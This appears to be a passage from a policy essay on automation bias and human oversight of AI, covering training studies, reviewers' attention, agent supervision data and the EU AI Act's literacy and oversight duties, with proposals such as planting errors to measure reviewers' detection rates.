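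Twenty hours is far more training than drivers get, and it covered exactly the skill the doctors needed, so the trial shows that such training is not enough to protect people from wrong advice. It can't show how much the training helped, because every doctor received it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. The trial also planted errors in half of the cases, but doctors would meet errors far less often in everyday use and would probably expect them less.

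Other evidence suggests that knowing about AI may leave people more confident than accurate. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, 2026) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

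This matters for checking because people have no reason to recheck an answer they think is right. But the finding is a correlation among people who already differed in what they knew, so it does not show that a course in AI literacy would make anyone overconfident. Knowing how a model works also differs from knowing which questions it gets wrong, and only the latter helps a person decide which answers to check. The experiments with drivers suggested the same.

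Encountering a wrong answer has the best record of the lessons tested on decision aids, and it would be easy to arrange with a language model. An employer could give new users a set of tasks from their own work in which some of the model's answers were wrong, then show them which wrong answers they had accepted. The Berlin experiments suggest that this would increase checking for a few hours. It is less clear that the effect would last for months, since the Volvo drivers' early caution faded within weeks.

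### Watching and reviewing

Someone who reviews a decision aid's output, or a language model's draft, does not have to watch continuously, because the output stays on the screen. The reviewer can start when rested, take a break, reread a sentence and look something up. A ten-second lapse in concentration delays the reviewer by ten seconds, but in that time a car at 75 mph travels more than 1,000 feet.

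Some findings on watching, particularly the slow decline in detection over a watch and the effects of drowsiness, should therefore matter less for people who control their own pace. But a reviewer who has to clear a hundred items by the end of the day does not really control the pace.

Other findings do transfer, because they did not depend on long periods of monitoring. The doctors had over an hour for six cases. The mammogram readers judged one woman's X-rays at a time. The students who clicked through the spacecraft readings without taking them in could decide how long to spend on each diagnosis. All three groups made errors they might well have avoided without the aid. Reviewing removes some of the physical causes of lapses, but not those that come from expecting the answer to be right.

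The reward for checking also falls as a system improves. Suppose one in 50 of an aid's answers is wrong and a proper check takes three minutes. A reviewer who checks every answer spends an average of two and a half hours for each error found. If the aid makes a tenth as many errors, that rises to 25 hours. This time is more noticeable to a reviewer, who loses it from the working day, than to a driver, who has to sit in the car anyway, so reviewers may be more tempted to skip checks.

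The difference between omission and commission errors gives a rough guide to what training can do for a reviewer. A wrong statement in an answer is like the wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment, and a briefing reduced those errors. An omission is like the events that the aid never announced, and no briefing, order or prompt helped with them. A lawyer reviewing a model's summary of a contract can check each clause it mentions, but nothing in the summary points to a missing clause.

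AI agents are blurring the line between reviewing and watching. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. The user can review and approve each step, or watch the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong, as a driver does with Level 2 automation.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compares new and experienced users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, using records of their sessions. New users let the agent run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

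Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving individual actions to monitoring and stepping in when needed. The extra interruptions are evidence that experienced users have not simply stopped paying attention, and knowing where an agent tends to go wrong may tell them when to step in. But the figures count only the interruptions people made, not the mistakes they let through. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave early, and they may give the agent different work. To find out whether experienced users catch more mistakes, an experiment could plant errors in an agent's work, as Qazi and colleagues did with the doctors' advice, and compare how many new and experienced users catch.

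## What AI literacy duties require, and which failures they reach

The EU's AI Act requires nearly every organisation that makes or uses AI to teach people about it. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a policy brief by Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), describes the EU as the only region with binding duties of this kind. The Act's stricter duties on human oversight cover only the systems it classes as high-risk, and do not apply yet.

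### Article 4 before and after July 2026

Article 3(56) of the Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" of providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market; deployers, who use the systems under their own authority; and the people the systems affect. The definition covers what a person knows and can do, but not whether the person is still doing it at the end of a shift.

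From 2 February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf, such as contractors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives both versions. The new wording requires organisations to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

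The old wording required a result, though it defined that result loosely. An employer who ran a course could in principle still have breached it if the staff learned nothing. Under the new wording, running a suitable course is probably enough to comply.

EU legislators justified the change in the amending regulation's eighth recital by saying that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and created extra work, particularly for smaller firms, and that literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of sanctions. The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on the Act, to recommend common objectives. The Board could include attention among them.

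National authorities enforce Article 4. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from before the amendment, gives August 2026 as the start of their supervision. Even under the older, stricter wording, the Commission said that employers did not have to measure their employees' knowledge. It also said that penalties would be more likely if there was proof that a lack of training had caused an incident. Employers therefore have good reason to keep attendance records, but much less reason to find out whether the training helps employees catch more errors.

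### Oversight of high-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, or because it is a safety component of a product that the laws listed in Annex I cover.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under its fourth paragraph, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

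- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act names as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- intervene or stop it.

Article 26 requires deployers, usually the overseers' employers, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

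These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Legislators postponed the date for the uses from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Velasco and colleagues point out that the amendment did not change the content of the high-risk duties. Of these duties, only Article 4 applies until December 2027.

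### Who the duties leave out

These rules mostly do not cover the drivers who have supplied much of the evidence on supervision. The Act does not treat someone using an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity as a deployer, so owners of Level 2 cars have no duty to train themselves. Carmakers' duty covers their own staff but not their customers.

A company whose sales staff drive Level 2 cars could be a deployer, but Articles 14 and 26 still would not apply directly. The Act leaves high-risk systems in cars mainly to vehicle law, which should eventually include matching requirements. The driver assistance might not be high-risk, because the amended definition of a safety component excludes functions meant solely for convenience or user assistance. In that case, the two articles would not apply at all.

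Providers of some office systems can also exempt themselves from Article 14's requirements on automation bias. Under Article 6(3), a provider can assess its own system as posing no significant risk, for example because it only supports a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that people over-rely on systems of this kind.

### The duties and the five steps

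The table matches each duty with the step it mainly affects between knowing a limit and acting on it in time. This matching is an interpretation, since the Act does not divide supervision into steps.

| Duty | Step | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: support AI literacy | Know the limit | Lessons raised quiz scores, but drivers forgot limits they never encountered |
| Article 14(4)(a): enable overseers to understand limitations and monitor | Know the limit, keep looking | People who had heard that a routine would sometimes fail still watched a reliable one too little |
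| Article 14(4)(b): enable them to remain aware of automation bias | Recall it at the right moment | A briefing cut students' commission errors by about a third but not their omission errors, and did not help airline crews |
| Article 14(4)(c): enable them to interpret output | Notice the failure | Some students opened readings that contradicted an aid and still accepted its wrong diagnosis |
| Article 14(4)(d) and (e): enable them to override or stop the system | Act in time | Drivers with a fuller lesson took over about 0.8 seconds sooner, but the car had announced each takeover |
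| Article 14(3)(a): measures built into the system | Keep looking | Reminders shortened drivers' lapses without clearly reducing their total |
| Article 26(2): competence and training | Know the limit, notice the failure | Students who had met one of an aid's mistakes were less likely to follow a later one, though the groups were small |
| Article 26(2): support | Depends on what the employer provides | Breaks and feedback reduced the decline in detection |

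The duties are most specific about knowledge, which is what training improves most. Keeping supervisors attentive depends on measures in the system and on "support", which the Act does not define. An employer could count either a telephone helpline or a ten-minute break every half-hour as support. Article 26(3) also leaves employers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures.

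One rule, Article 14(5), does not depend on anyone's awareness. When a high-risk system identifies people remotely by their biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 4%. The real figure would be higher, because two people who expect the system to be right will tend to make the same mistakes. Skitka's students made as many errors in pairs as they did alone, but they worked together, and the Act requires separate checks.

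### What a regulator suggests teaching

Guidance on the literacy duty focuses on what courses should cover. At a minimum, the Commission wanted organisations to ensure a general understanding of AI, consider whether they provide or deploy it and what risks their systems pose, and fit the teaching to their staff. It warned that only asking staff to read the instructions for use might be "ineffective and insufficient". Walter Huang crashed despite the warnings in his Tesla's manual, which supports that view.

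Germany's Federal Network Agency gives more detail in the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, which it has updated for the new Article 4. It suggests teaching in stages:

1. the basics of data and AI, with their terms and history, an overview of the technologies, and general opportunities and risks, perhaps through role play;
2. the organisation's role, the technical side of the AI it uses, and the specific risks and legal classification of that AI;
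3. training for particular roles, with a technical, legal or ethical focus, for example.

The agency describes this list as "neither binding nor exhaustive", and employers may choose different content.

Suppose a firm uses software to rank job applicants and one employee checks 200 rankings a day. After all three stages, she could explain how the software works, who is responsible for it, and why it might rank some groups unfairly. She would also know what an error looks like, which would help. But nothing on the list concerns sustaining attention, fatigue or breaks. Unless her employer added these topics, she would not learn that detection tends to fall early in a watch, that people can open the right evidence without taking it in, or what to do when she notices herself approving rankings without reading them.

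The agency also recommends regular evaluation and refresher training. It gives changes in the system, its use or the technology as examples of reasons for a refresher. The experiments suggest another, that caution fades even when the system stays the same. A firm evaluating its training would discover this by planting a few wrong rankings, but might miss it by repeating the quiz.

Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. They suggest this is because companies mostly train people to be productive with AI, courses don't have to meet a minimum standard, and the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public. They propose that anyone overseeing a high-risk system should pass a documented competence assessment, reviewed at least once a year. This would test more than attendance, and the required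 skills include recognising malfunctions and knowing when to intervene. But a person taking an annual assessment is probably rested and expecting errors, and may be neither during routine work.

### A knowledge remedy for an attention problem

The main objection to these duties is that they address a lack of knowledge, when the failure is a lapse of attention. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) cites recital 20 of the Act, which describes the aim as giving people "the necessary notions" to make informed decisions. A radiologist who overlooks an unmarked tumour late in the day already has that knowledge, as did Walter Huang, who had described his car's fault to a friend.

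Laux and Ruschemeier make a legal version of this objection. They write that psychologists understand automation bias mainly as misplaced attention. Its likely causes include tiredness, workload, task complexity, interface design, and whether people must answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but most of the other causes lie with the employer or the individual. Yet the Act names automation bias only in the provider's duties. They also see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet this duty simply by telling overseers that the bias exists.

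A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes further and argues that a policy is not human-centred if it ignores people's tendency to take shortcuts. It favours Green's proposal to rely less on individual overseers. Institutions would instead have to justify and evaluate their AI systems and submit them for democratic approval.

How much the objection matters depends on how many overseers already know the limits. In the earlier invented example, people who knew the limit completed each of the other four steps 90% of the time. Suppose that people who do not know it never catch the failure, an assumption that slightly favours teaching. The table compares teaching everyone the limit with raising the completion rate for each of those four steps to 95% while leaving knowledge as it is.

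| Overseers who know the limit at the start | Failures caught at the start | After teaching everyone | After improving the later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 46% | 66% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% | 66% | 77% |

Teaching users a system's limits is the better use of resources when many don't know them, but a poor use when nearly everyone does. A duty that requires only teaching therefore does the most good when a system is new to its users, and less once they have learned its faults.

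### Replies to the objection

Defenders of the Act can point out that Article 14 imposes a design duty as well as an information duty. Its third paragraph provides for measures built into the system where technically feasible. A screen could hide the software's ranking until the reviewer has recorded her own, or slow her down when she approves ten in a row within seconds. Such measures work even if the reviewer has forgotten her training. However, the same paragraph allows oversight through "either one or both" of built-in measures and measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. A provider may therefore argue that a page of recommendations to employers is enough, although it would still have to show that people can oversee the system effectively.

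Laux and Ruschemeier rely on the word "effectively" to argue that measures to raise awareness have to work, and that the Act should require steps that make automation bias less likely. They also think it plausible that employers share the duty, because an overseer's "necessary" training under Article 26 should cover the bias that Article 14 names. This is an interpretation by two legal scholars, and a provider facing a fine would probably contest it.

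Literacy training can also protect attention indirectly, by teaching the people who design the work. Article 4 covers staff who deal with the operation and use of AI, which can include the manager who sets the reviewer's quota. A manager who learns how much short breaks help can change the rota once, and every reviewer benefits without having to remember anything. This may be the best use of a literacy budget, since a rested manager makes the decision well before anyone's attention fails. But managers would have to be taught about attention, which neither the Commission's minimum content nor the German list mentions.

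Some failures do begin with misunderstanding, and the Williston crash may be one of them. The Commission gave the example of a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate, and said they should learn about specific risks such as hallucination, the model's tendency to make things up. Someone who doesn't know that a language model can invent a court case has no reason to look the case up, however alert they are. For the millions of people who have only recently begun using such tools at work, a duty to teach the basics probably helps more than a duty to schedule breaks.

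### Proving that an overseer was unaware

Even a generous reading of Article 14 is difficult to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single bad decision is rarely enough to show that automation bias caused it. Researchers establish the bias from many decisions, usually in an experiment, and re-creating an employer's oversight process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers had learned about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

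A court may also be unable to determine what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, the provider of a hiring tool promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised 80%, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who approves the list may have trusted the tool too much, or may have judged correctly that the process was fair.

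Laux and Ruschemeier also warn against the opposite error, rejecting correct output. An overseer who constantly hears about automation bias may start to do this, harming the employer and the people affected by the decisions. A regulator who counts only wrongly accepted outputs would encourage such rejections.

They thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon, so they proposed adding a "state of research" clause to the harmonised standards, the technical specifications that help providers comply. The clause would require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with research on how people interact with AI. The EU did amend the Act a year later, but left the sentence on automation bias unchanged. The delay to the standards gives their drafters more time to take up the proposal.

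### What a duty aimed at attention would specify

EU law already has a model for a duty that does not rely on knowledge. Its drivers' hours rules require most lorry drivers to take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel, however much they know about fatigue. A comparable duty for people who oversee AI would set:

- the longest period of continuous oversight, and the break that follows it;
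- the number of items or systems one person may oversee, and the other work they may do at the same time;
- how often overseers meet known errors, and how soon they learn which ones they missed;
- the share of those errors they must catch late in a shift as well as early, and the share of correct outputs they may wrongly reject;
- what the employer must do if the results fall short, such as shortening the shift, adding a second reviewer or withdrawing the system.

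Suppose an employer plants four wrong rankings among the 200 a reviewer checks each day. After 20 working days she has seen 80, and if she has caught 64, her detection rate is 80%, give or take about nine points. A team of ten would see 800 in a month, enough to detect a fall of about eight points in the detection rate between the first and second halves of the shift. The employer knows the right answer for each planted error, so misses are much easier to prove, at least for mistakes that are not matters of judgement. If the software itself gets one ranking in 500 wrong, planting also makes errors 11 times as frequent, which should make reviewers more ready to report one.

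Planting errors would take about 2% of the reviewers' time, and the employer would have to remove every missed one before it affected an applicant. Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing each oversight scheme for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but expect little willingness to impose it on all high-risk systems. They also caution that measures fixed in advance for every use would miss important differences between workplaces. The laboratory results varied with the task, which counts against a single legal break time. Requiring employers to test their own arrangements and meet a detection rate would avoid this problem, though the authorities would have to decide what rate is good enough for a hiring tool or a border check.

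Most of this would fit the Act's current wording. Breaks and workload limits could count as the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, or as measures the provider identifies for the deployer under Article 14. Standards could specify them without another amendment.

The same approach would be hard to apply to private drivers, because they have no employer to set their hours and nobody can safely plant failures in a car on a public road. The closest equivalents are simulated failures during training, and in-car monitoring that responds to where the driver looks. Vehicle and licensing law would have to require both.
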